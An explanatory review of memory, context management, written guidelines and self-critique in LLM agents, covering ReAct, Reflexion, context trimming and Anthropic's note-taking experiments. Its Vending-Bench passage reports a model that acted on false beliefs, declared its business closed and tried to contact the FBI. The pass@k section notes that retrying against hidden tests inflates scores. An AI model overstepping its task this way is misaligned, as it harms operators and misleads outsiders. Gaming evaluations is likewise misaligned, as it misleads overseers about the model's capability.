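# Short-term memory, written guidelines and self-critique in LLM agents: how they work without fine-tuning, and how good the evidence is

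## What can be changed in an LLM agent without training it?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses again. Such agents fix software, operate websites and answer questions that take several searches. A developer can change an agent's behaviour by training its model further or by changing the text the model is given. Changing the text usually means keeping a record of what the agent has just done, supplying written guidelines drawn from past work, or having a model criticise the agent's work.

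These techniques became common with a wave of papers in 2023. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) laid the groundwork by having a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. Five months later, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had agents write notes on their failed attempts and read them before trying again. Also in 2023, Generative Agents simulated a town whose 25 characters kept written records of what they saw, and Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved working routines as code. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) traces the development from these systems to the much larger range of designs in use now.

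A language model takes in text and computes, piece by piece, which text is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training (the Google model in the main ReAct experiments had 540 billion of them). Fine-tuning is further training that changes these weights. Without it, the model keeps nothing between calls. Its information about the current task comes from the text that the surrounding software sends with each call, which must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at one time. This software, called the scaffold or, by many authors, the "harness", builds the prompts, runs the actions and stores text between steps.

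### One task, step by step

A chore from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), illustrates the loop. Yao and colleagues wrote out several ALFWorld chores by hand as worked examples for their agent to imitate. In one of them, the task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table.

The scaffold begins with a description of the room (thirteen cabinets, a fridge, a sink, a dining table and so on) and the task. The agent first writes a thought that a lettuce is probably in the fridge, on the table or in the sink, so it should check those in turn. This thought is added to the record but doesn't change anything in the kitchen. The agent's first action is to go to the fridge, and the simulator replies that the fridge is closed. The agent opens it and finds a cup, an egg and two potatoes. It then goes to the dining table, finds a lettuce among the cutlery,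 takes it to the sink, cleans it, goes back to the table and puts it down. The agent takes eight actions in all, with five thoughts in between.

Before each of those actions, the scaffold sends the model a single prompt containing the worked examples, the task and everything that has happened so far. The model returns a line, which the scaffold runs in the simulator. The scaffold then adds the line and the simulator's reply to the record and sends it all again. When the agent sets off for the sink with a lettuce in its hand, the model's only record of the lettuce is the sentence in the prompt saying the agent picked it up and the thoughts that mention it. If the scaffold deleted that text, the model could not tell that the agent was holding a lettuce.

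In symbols, at step $t$ the agent draws its action $a_t$ as follows:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t, M)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible action; $x$ is the task; $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the history of observations and actions so far; and $M$ is stored text from outside the current attempt. The notation combines that of Yao and colleagues, who condition the action on the history, with that of *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which pairs an external memory with a model whose weights are frozen. The complete history of one attempt is called its trajectory. Because the agent draws its actions from a probability distribution, the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another, so a small reported gain may be due to chance.

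Fine-tuning changes $\theta$. Short-term memory, guidelines and critique leave $\theta$ as it is and change only $h_t$ and $M$.

Developers have practical reasons to change an agent's text instead of its weights. Fine-tuning a model for each new field is expensive and makes it less general, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillsBench*. It is also often impossible, because the companies behind many of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Shinn and colleagues counted readability among the advantages of their notes. A person can open the file, find the bad advice and delete it, which nobody can do with 540 billion weights. Developers can also reuse the file with the next model. Li and colleagues found about two million "skills", packages of written instructions for agents, in public collections. However, the text takes up room in the context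 window and costs money on every call, and a bad entry does harm for as long as it stays there. Du warns that one bad entry can spoil many later steps, because the agent's decisions determine what it stores, which then shapes its later decisions.

### Where each addition enters the loop

The table places the additions in the lettuce task. The example wording is invented.

| Addition | When the scaffold inserts it | Text it might add | Part of the formula |
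|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | Before every action | "Fridge 1 checked: no lettuce. Now holding lettuce 1, not yet cleaned." | $h_t$ |
| Reflection | At the start of a retry, after a failure | "Last time I put the lettuce down without washing it. Go to the sink first." | $M$ |
| Guideline | At the start of a new task | "If an object must be clean, wash it before carrying it to its destination." | $M$ |
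| Critique | After a draft action or a finished attempt | "The task asks for a clean lettuce and this one has not been in the sink." | $h_t$ |

Short-term memory is what the agent keeps from the current attempt. In its simplest form, it is the raw history. Eight actions in a kitchen fit easily into any modern context window, but a week of work on a large program does not. When the history is too long, the scaffold has to drop the oldest steps, replace them with a summary, or let the model keep working notes.

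Reflections and guidelines are both kept after the attempt that produced them, in a memory bank that the scaffold reads when it builds the next prompt. A reflection concerns one failed attempt and may help on a retry of the same task, while a guideline is meant for tasks the agent has not seen. In Luo and colleagues' formal definition, reflection turns a single trajectory into a note, whereas what they call "experience" turns a batch of similar trajectories into a set of rules far shorter than the trajectories combined. Most of the guideline systems discussed later produce their rules automatically, but people can write them too, and the curated skills in SkillsBench are guidelines in this sense, sometimes with scripts attached.

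A critique is a judgement on work in progress. In self-critique, the same model writes the critique and then revises the work. A second-model critic is a separate model, or a fresh instance of the same one, that reads the work and comments on it. The critique normally disappears when the task ends. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore treat such feedback as improving a single episode unless a memory extends it. Critique and reflection overlap, since a critique becomes a reflection when the scaffold saves it for the next attempt.

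### Where the feedback comes from

A model needs some indication of whether its work was good before it can write a useful reflection or critique. That indication can come from three sources, and published studies with similar headline results often use different ones.

An oracle label is the correct answer or true score, given to the system during the task even though nobody would have it in real use. Environment feedback is evidence that the agent produces by acting, such as an error message or a test result. It can contain little detail. For example, ALFWorld responds to a failed action with "Nothing happens", which shows that something went wrong but not what. The last kind of feedback is the model's own judgement, with no outside evidence. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, uses a similar division but groups oracle answers with tools and search engines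 as external information. Separating them is more useful here because a deployed agent can run a program but cannot look up the correct answer.

A little arithmetic shows what an oracle label does to a result. Suppose a model gets a share $p$ of its answers right at the first try. When it revises, it repairs a wrong answer with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $d$. The change in accuracy is then

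$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c - p\,d$$

If the system has access to the correct label and stops revising once the answer is right, $d$ is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Accuracy will usually rise even if the model revises by guessing at random. For example, if a model scores 60% on a test with four options per question, replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the other three options raises its score to about 73%.

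Experiments support this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) first followed earlier work in using the correct label to decide when a model should stop revising. It then removed the label so that the models had to decide for themselves, and accuracy fell for every model on every benchmark tested. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measures the label's contribution more precisely. It told five models whether each answer was right or wrong, but never gave them the correct answer. Compared with unaided self-reflection, this one bit of feedback added between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). Much of the gain came from answers that were already right, because models that were told so kept their answers at least 97% of the time. In the formula, the label worked largely by lowering $d$ towards zero.

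The source of feedback also matters for current models and for stored notes. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra that kept a working memory while it did household tasks in kitchens with varying layouts. It succeeded in 95.0% of episodes across four tasks when it could see each episode's official success and score while writing its notes, and in 77.5% when it could not. Notes written without the official results still helped. Over the last five episodes of each task, the mean score was 71.2 with no working memory, 90.0 with those notes and 98.0 with notes informed by the official results. Each condition was a single pass through 20 scenes per task, so the figures for individual tasks are uncertain, but the overall drop of 14 successes in 80 episodes is hard to dismiss.

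Some kinds of feedback are hard to categorize, especially program tests. If the agent writes its own tests and runs them, the result is environment feedback, which is only as good as the tests. If it runs the hidden tests that will later grade it, the result is effectively an oracle label. Reflexion uses different feedback for different tasks: the reference answer on factual questions, a hand-written rule for spotting a stuck agent on household tasks, and self-written tests on programming tasks. Guideline systems are similarly hard to categorize. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested two of them with the true reward, because the model-written verdicts used in earlier work proved noisy. This makes the retest cleaner but, in this one respect, easier than real use.

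### The benchmarks, and two terms for reading them

Five benchmarks recur in this literature.

- ALFWorld has six types of household chore, among them heating, cooling or cleaning an object and then putting it somewhere. Agents usually face a set of 134 tasks in rooms that do not occur in the training data.
- HotpotQA is a collection of 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia, which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *HotpotQA*. Answering one takes facts from more than one article. In the agent version the model can search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.
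- HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote by hand, with 7.7 tests per problem on average.
- WebArena sets 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and checks whether the agent reached the goal. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) released it with *WebArena*, their best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. That gap is history, but many guideline systems were tested on these sites.
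- SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight domains, from natural science to office work. Each agent attempts them with and without written skills, and fixed tests grade the outcome.

The usual score on HumanEval is pass@1, the share of tasks solved by the single answer that the system submits. It belongs to a family, pass@k, in which a task counts as solved if any of $k$ answers passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating $n$ answers per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging

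$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over all problems. For $k = 1$ this reduces to $c/n$. The choice of $k$ makes an enormous difference: their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer each and 70.2% with a hundred. They also observe that pass@k is what one would get if an oracle that knew the tests picked the best of the $k$ answers. So an agent that retries until the hidden tests pass has earned a pass@k score, whatever its authors call it. Shinn and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier programming systems, and used self-written tests so that their own result would qualify as pass@1.

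Yao and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see how much it contributed. When they removed the thoughts from their worked examples and kept the actions, the best success rate on ALFWorld across six prompts fell from 71% to 45%. This looks like strong evidence that written reasoning helps an agent act, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the examples in other ways and attributed the performance to how closely they resembled the task being tested. Yao and colleagues had chosen their ALFWorld examples separately for each type of chore, so an agent asked to clean a lettuce had already read an example of cleaning something.

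## What does a record of recent actions do for an agent?

An agent can use a record of its recent actions to track what it has already tried and identify which part of its plan comes next. Without the record, it may well repeat those actions.

In *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), agents in ALFWorld succeeded in 56.7% of runs when they kept their full history and in 22.0% when the scaffold deleted old messages. Keeping only the plan, or reinserting it later, did not restore the full-history success rate, so the agents evidently needed other parts of the record too. Mehta and Datta also replayed fixed sequences of actions to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, with and without the messages that contained the plan, and compared the model's internal activations just before each action. The difference in activations shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first action after the plan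 and the second. Perhaps the latest actions and results soon carry most of the information about the agent's progress, which would help explain why the plan alone was not enough.

If an agent keeps the full record, every call includes the whole history, so the total number of tokens the model processes over a long task grows much faster than the number of steps.

### Five ways to handle a long history

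Suppose a coding agent has spent 40 turns on a bug. Its instructions and the task take up 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and companies charge for. Each turn adds 300 tokens of the agent's reasoning and action, and 1,600 tokens of tool output. These sizes are invented, but the proportion is realistic. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that tool output makes up about 84% of an average turn in SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for fixing software. At turn 3, the agent read a configuration file. At turn 12, it tried a fix, and the tests failed. The table shows what the model would receive on its 41st call.

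| Option | Tokens in the prompt | Configuration file from turn 3 | Failed fix from turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 79,000 | Complete | Complete, with the test report |
| Sliding window of the last 10 turns | 22,000 | Gone | Gone, so the agent may try it again |
| Tool outputs dropped, except the last 10 | 31,300 | The agent can see that it opened the file, but not the contents | The edit remains, the test report is gone |
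| Summary of turns 1–21, then turns 22–40 in full | 40,100 | Only what the summary mentions | Only what the summary mentions |
| Last 10 turns plus a notes file | 22,500 | Only what the agent wrote down | Only what the agent wrote down |

Keeping the full history loses no information, but the agent's first 40 calls would add up to 1.6 million tokens of input. A sliding window uses the fewest tokens but loses the most information.

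Observation masking, as Lindenbauer and colleagues call it, is a compromise: the scaffold keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder, 10 tokens long in their setup. If the scaffold keeps the last $M$ outputs, the prompt at turn $t$ contains the outputs of turns $t-M$ to $t-1$ in full and a placeholder for each earlier one.

The first 40 calls now total about 0.9 million tokens. The prompt still grows, but more slowly. After 200 turns it would hold about 81,000 tokens, compared with 383,000 for the full history. A variant in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) stores the original outputs elsewhere and lets the agent retrieve one by its number.

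Having a model summarize older turns limits the length of the prompt. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, the scaffold waits until 31 turns have built up, then has a model summarize the oldest 21 and leaves the last 10 unchanged. With a 1,000-token summary, our agent's prompt would vary between 23,000 and 61,000 tokens however long the task lasted. But each new summary draws on the previous one, so a detail that one summary leaves out is missing from all later ones, and a mistake in one can pass into the next.

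An agent that keeps notes in files decides what to write down and when to read it. The notes can remain available after earlier text has left the context window, and even after the task ends. But writing and reading them takes extra actions, and a note is useless if the agent never opens the file.

Commercial coding agents combine these methods. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code trims old tool results, moves large ones out of the prompt, and replaces the history with a structured summary when the context window is nearly full. OpenAI's Codex compresses the history at a set limit and keeps the user's most recent messages. Letting the model decide when to compress is difficult. *CTXAgent* cites an experiment in which models with a tool for compressing their own history did not recognise, without being prompted, when that history had degraded.

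### Is a summary better than deleting old output?

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared summaries with placeholders, which would seem to preserve less. They ran SWE-agent with five model set-ups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each repair. Each set-up ran with the full history, with old outputs replaced by placeholders, and with summaries. Each table cell gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

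| Model | Full history | Old outputs dropped | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

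The 95% intervals on the solve rates extend 3 to 4.5 points either way, so most differences within a row could be chance. The savings are much clearer. Both methods cut costs roughly in half, except with Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, whose attempts were too short for either method to save much. Summaries were not consistently better than placeholders on solve rate or cost.

Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that an agent can have these savings without a significant loss in performance, but trimming did harm in one of their five set-ups. The solve rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode was 4 points lower with old outputs dropped and 9 points lower with summaries, and both losses were significant by their own test.

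Part of the extra cost of summaries came from longer attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with placeholders and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. The pattern was different for the smallest model, Qwen3-32B, where dropping outputs lengthened attempts by 13%. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost.

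When an agent drops old outputs, the number of recent ones it keeps has to be tuned. Keeping the last 10 worked best in SWE-agent, but when the researchers used the same number in OpenHands, another coding scaffold, performance fell drastically. OpenHands leaves failed retries in the history, and these count towards the limit. With a higher limit, dropping outputs again matched summaries on a sample of 50 problems. On 50 problems in SWE-agent, a hybrid that dropped old outputs first and summarised only as a last resort cost 7% less than dropping outputs alone and 11% less than summaries alone. It also solved 2.6 percentage points more, a difference of about one problem. The hybrid saved no money when its settings were chosen carelessly.

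These results may be compatible with the steep fall that Mehta and Datta found. An ALFWorld observation is often a single sentence, so deleting old messages saves little text and removes facts about the kitchen. A coding agent's observations can run to thousands of tokens, and the agent can usually reopen a file. The placeholders also leave a list of everything the agent has done. Lindenbauer and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to environments where tools return short answers.

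A newer comparison in *ContextWeaver* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 26 software tasks, with a cap of $3 per task. A sliding window solved 72.3%, retrieval of old steps by keyword 71.8%, the full history 67.9% and model-written summaries 64.1%. The summaries also cost the most, at $3.51 per task against $2.54 for the window, once the cost of writing them is included. The ranking is uncertain because each task is worth almost 4 points and the summary runs varied by 8 points either way. *ContextWeaver*'s own method, which selects earlier steps according to how later ones depend on them, also solved 72.3%. On a larger set of 186 tasks with the same model, this more complex method had only a small advantage over the sliding window. It solved two tasks in every run that the window never solved, and the window solved one task in every run that it never solved.

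The best amount of history may depend on the model. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained separate context managers for several agents that search for information. The managers for stronger agents learned to keep more text, averaging about 7,000 tokens for GLM and 1,900 for DeepSeek. A fixed summarising policy helped the weaker agents most and made GLM worse. A summariser tuned for an older model might therefore discard text that a newer, stronger model could use.

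### How a longer record can hurt

A model may use the full history poorly even when it fits in the context window. Lindenbauer and colleagues cite earlier findings that models overlook relevant facts in the middle of long inputs. In three of their five set-ups, the cheapest method also solved more problems than keeping the full history.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine. The models ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day, and a run could last 2,000 messages. In most experiments, the model received the last 30,000 tokens of history and could keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a database searchable by meaning. Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with history windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger windows.

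That result comes from only five runs per setting, in a test where luck matters a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main experiment, ended with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, below the $500 it started with. Five runs of a weak model can't establish a general rule about window size. There is better evidence that breakdowns did not cluster around the time the window filled up, which suggests that forgetting was not the main cause.

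Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run started to go wrong when the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and sent its helper to stock goods that weren't there. The mistake stayed in the record, and a longer window would have kept it there longer. The model also misread the rules and concluded that the business was about to fail. Its later messages built on these errors. It wrote to an executive team that did not exist, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

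The notes may not have helped either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never read them back, though Backlund and Petersson say the writing itself may have helped it reason. Automatic retrieval can also fail. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries before each task. The model received the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

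Outdated notes can also be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory.

### Anthropic's 2025 test of context editing

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, a product announcement from September 2025, introduced two features. Context editing clears old tool calls and their results as the context window fills up, much like the method that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested. The memory tool lets the model create, read and change files outside the window. On an internal set of search tasks, context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and the two features together improved it by 39%. If both gains were measured against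 the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone.

Anthropic gave no baseline score, number of tasks or number of runs. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28%, or from 60% to 83%, and without a measure of spread, outsiders can't tell how much of it was luck. The company's evaluation shows that the features helped on tasks it chose, with the model it was launching, but not how they compare with simpler alternatives. In a separate web search test of 100 turns, context editing used 84% fewer tokens and let agents finish work that would otherwise have run out of context. A plain sliding window also prevents this, but Anthropic reported no comparison with one.

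### Notes that agents write for themselves

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) is far more detailed. It defines memory as knowledge from experience that lasts from one session to the next, which excludes summaries made to continue a single conversation. Some of its experiments involve one very long task. Others involve notes passed between tasks, which are similar to the guidelines discussed later.

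The long task was Pokémon Red, a video game in which badges mark the player's progress. Each model could keep notes in a folder. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, Anthropic compared the folders of an old model and a new one after about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a separate file for every battle, item and character it met, and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus one overview file, and had won four badges.

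The older model's notes went out of date as the game changed, and it spent more and more effort maintaining them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "main" folder, then created six files and deleted nine over the next 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out whatever the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and kept plans, routes and rules it had tested. For instance, after failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, it recorded that changing the timing of its button presses had worked. Claude Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

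Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have played better with any notes, or with none, so the extra badges don't show that its tidy notes helped. To separate the effect of the notes from that of the model, someone would have to give Fable 5 the old model's folder, or take its notes away.

Anthropic did make that kind of comparison on another task. Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database, starting a new session for each one and keeping only a folder of notes. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026) reports that memory raised Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833. These are large gains from text alone, but the agent was given the correct answer after every question (an oracle label), which makes writing reliable notes much easier than it would be in most workplaces.

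Given this feedback, Sonnet 4.6 filled its folder with untested guesses, while Opus 4.7 marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model whose entries mostly recorded both a rule and the reason for trusting it.

More explicit instructions helped the older model most. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before fewer than half of its answers, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its explanations for wrong answers, its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641, according to Lorica. A rigid rule could hurt stronger models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when they were told to record only failures. Anthropic now gives its leading models only brief guidance on when to make a note.

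### Reviewing notes offline

A model has to choose what to write down before it knows what will matter, and it may write down something false. Anthropic therefore tested a process it calls "dreaming", in which a model reviews the notes between sessions and compares them with the original logs.

In one Pokémon game, Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. A one-way drop near the entrance leads back to the earlier road. Claude wrongly noted that a nearby building, which it used as a landmark, was on the east side, so it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and went over the drop. When play continued with the wrong note, Claude fell back three times, retreated to the previous town, and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran the offline review on the same folder. Claude found that the note contradicted the logs and rewrote it. When play continued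 with the corrected note, Claude reached the city.

This shows that a review can catch an error that an agent keeps acting on. How often a review would do this is unclear, because Anthropic ran it on a folder that it knew contained a harmful mistake. The repair also depended on the raw logs, because without them the review would have had nothing to check Claude's notes against.

Offline sessions can also build new reference material. Anthropic had Opus 5 agents write a wiki (a set of linked pages) about some 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. It then scored answers to 25 questions by the share of grading criteria they met. Answers using only the wiki scored 13% after two building sessions and 48% after 128. Answers using only search scored 53%, and those using both search and the full wiki scored 61%.

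The combination also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, or half a million over 25 questions. That is roughly 3,900 tokens for each of the 128 building sessions, and a session spent reading files and writing pages would surely use more. Such a wiki therefore saves tokens overall only if people ask a great many questions.

The benefit of a wiki depended on the kind of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required facts from several documents, Claude met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a search often found the answer in a single document, the wiki did not clearly help. In one case, the wiki grew to 203 kilobytes, although the ten documents it was meant to condense totaled 115.

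Shared notes also caused a problem when several agents wrote contract terms into one table at the same time. They overwrote each other's work, and a legal brief based on the table covered 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki so that each contract had its own page, with one author and exact quotations. The new brief covered all 57 facts. Because the revisions were based on failures on the same task, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the instructions would work on new contracts.

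Sources disagree about whether offline review is worthwhile. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that with strong models it brought no gain over letting the agent search its own logs. The article appeared on the blog of Hatchery, a company that promotes this approach, so the result needs the same caution as Anthropic's. The two findings are compatible if a strong model can work out from the logs, when it needs a fact, what a review would have written down in advance. In that case the review mainly does the work earlier, which is useful when many later tasks need the same facts.

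## Do written reflections help an agent retry a failed task?

Written reflections sometimes help an agent retry a failed task. In the most direct recent test, *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts at each task. In four of six settings, agents that read written reflections on their failures solved more tasks than agents that simply tried again, but in the other two they solved fewer. A reflection can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it can also commit the agent to a wrong explanation when a fresh attempt might have worked.

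Most of this research builds on Reflexion, the 2023 method of Shinn and colleagues.

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion has three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a writer turns a failure into a note. On attempt $k$ at task $x$, with the notes $M_k$ in memory, the steps are

$$\tau_k \sim \text{Actor}(x, M_k), \qquad r_k = \text{Evaluator}(\tau_k), \qquad s_k = \text{Writer}(\tau_k, r_k, M_k)$$

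Here $\tau_k$ is the trajectory, $r_k$ is the verdict (often just pass or fail) and $s_k$ is the new reflection. After a failure, the scaffold adds $s_k$ to the memory, resets the environment and starts the next attempt with the stored reflections in the prompt. It keeps only the latest one to three reflections so they fit in the context window. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

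The actor and the writer are language models, but the evaluator differs from task to task.

| Task | How the evaluator detects a failure | Notes kept |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | A hand-written rule: the agent has repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or has taken more than 30 actions. In a second version, a language model judges | 3 |
| HotpotQA | The agent's answer does not exactly match the true answer | 3 |
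| Programming | The program fails one of up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 1 |

Only the tests give the model writing the reflection much information about why an attempt failed. The ALFWorld rule detects only that an agent is stuck, and the HotpotQA check shows only that an answer is wrong, so in both cases the model has to work out the reason from the trajectory.

### The mug and the desk lamp

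Shinn and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a simulated bedroom. The agent searches the drawers for a mug and then goes to desk 1, where the simulator lists a mug and a desk lamp. It takes the mug and then starts looking for a lamp, although there is one on the desk. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the simulator returns "Nothing happens". It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one, twice tries to switch it on, and fails the task.

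In its reflection, the agent writes that it searched in the wrong order and should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to start there. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the success to the corrected order. But the agent still took the mug first, and because both objects were on the same desk, the order made no difference. The first attempt failed because the agent overlooked the lamp and walked away from it. The second probably succeeded because the agent knew the lamp's location, which it could have copied from its record without diagnosing anything. A plain retry might have worked too, since the first attempt had been one command away from success. To find out, someone would have to run the second attempt many times each with only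 the location, with only the advice about order, and with no note. Without such a test, a success after a reflection doesn't show that the reflection was right.

### The 2023 results

On ALFWorld, a GPT-3 agent using Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 attempts. A comparison agent with the same resets but no written notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt. Shinn and colleagues put Reflexion's advantage at 22 percentage points. For both the total and the advantage, a task counted as solved once any attempt succeeded.

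The HotpotQA experiment used 100 questions. With reflections, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% when it had to search Wikipedia for the facts, and the older text-davinci-003's rose from 30% to 55%. Between attempts, the evaluator compared each answer with the true one, an oracle label. Agents without reflections got the same help but never solved a question on a retry that they had failed on the first attempt. That baseline is surprisingly weak, and the lack of improvement did not hold up in the later test by Bai and colleagues.

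The best-known result is on HumanEval, where GPT-4 solved 80% of the problems with a single answer and 91% with Reflexion. On 40 hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, the number solved rose from three (7.5%) to six (15%). On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the score fell from 80% to 77%.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the fall to the tests that the model wrote. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed all their own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent submitted those programs without revising them. This explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but not why it did worse than the baseline, because those programs would have been wrong anyway. A better explanation is that the agent revised programs that already worked, since 59% of the MBPP programs that failed their own tests were correct.

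In two experiments, Reflexion did not clearly improve results. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and wrote no useful reflections. They concluded that Reflexion struggles with tasks that require a lot of exploration.

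### What the ablations found

Reflexion combines extra attempts with a check on each attempt and a written explanation. Shinn and colleagues tested the effects of the check and the explanation separately on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single answer from GPT-4 | 60% |
| Reflection, but no tests | 52% |
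| Tests, but no reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Reflection without tests made the agent worse. It could not tell whether a program already worked, so it kept editing and broke some working programs. With tests but no reflection, the agent saw the error messages and tried to fix the program directly, but solved no more problems than the baseline. It beat the baseline only when it had both tests and reflection. This fits the idea that the agent gets evidence from the tests and uses the reflection to turn it into a plan.

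However, 8% of 50 problems is four problems. Even if reflections turned four failures into successes and no successes into failures, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The ablation is some evidence that reflections help, but it is too small to establish that they do.

A second ablation, on HotpotQA, tested whether the agent needs a reflection or just a reminder of what it did. The agent received the relevant Wikipedia passages and only had to reason about them. Adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over storing only the last trajectory. The experiment again used the true answers to choose which questions the agent would retry, so the result applies to agents that know for certain when they have failed.

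### Reflections against plain retries

An agent's first attempt at a hard task often fails for reasons that have little to do with what it knows, and a second attempt can succeed by taking another path. A fair test therefore gives both agents the same number of attempts. Bai and colleagues also had both agents share the same first attempt, so that any difference arose after the first failure. They tested three models from 2026, none of them the strongest from its maker, on WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages. The table shows the share of tasks solved within six attempts.

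| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, reflections | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

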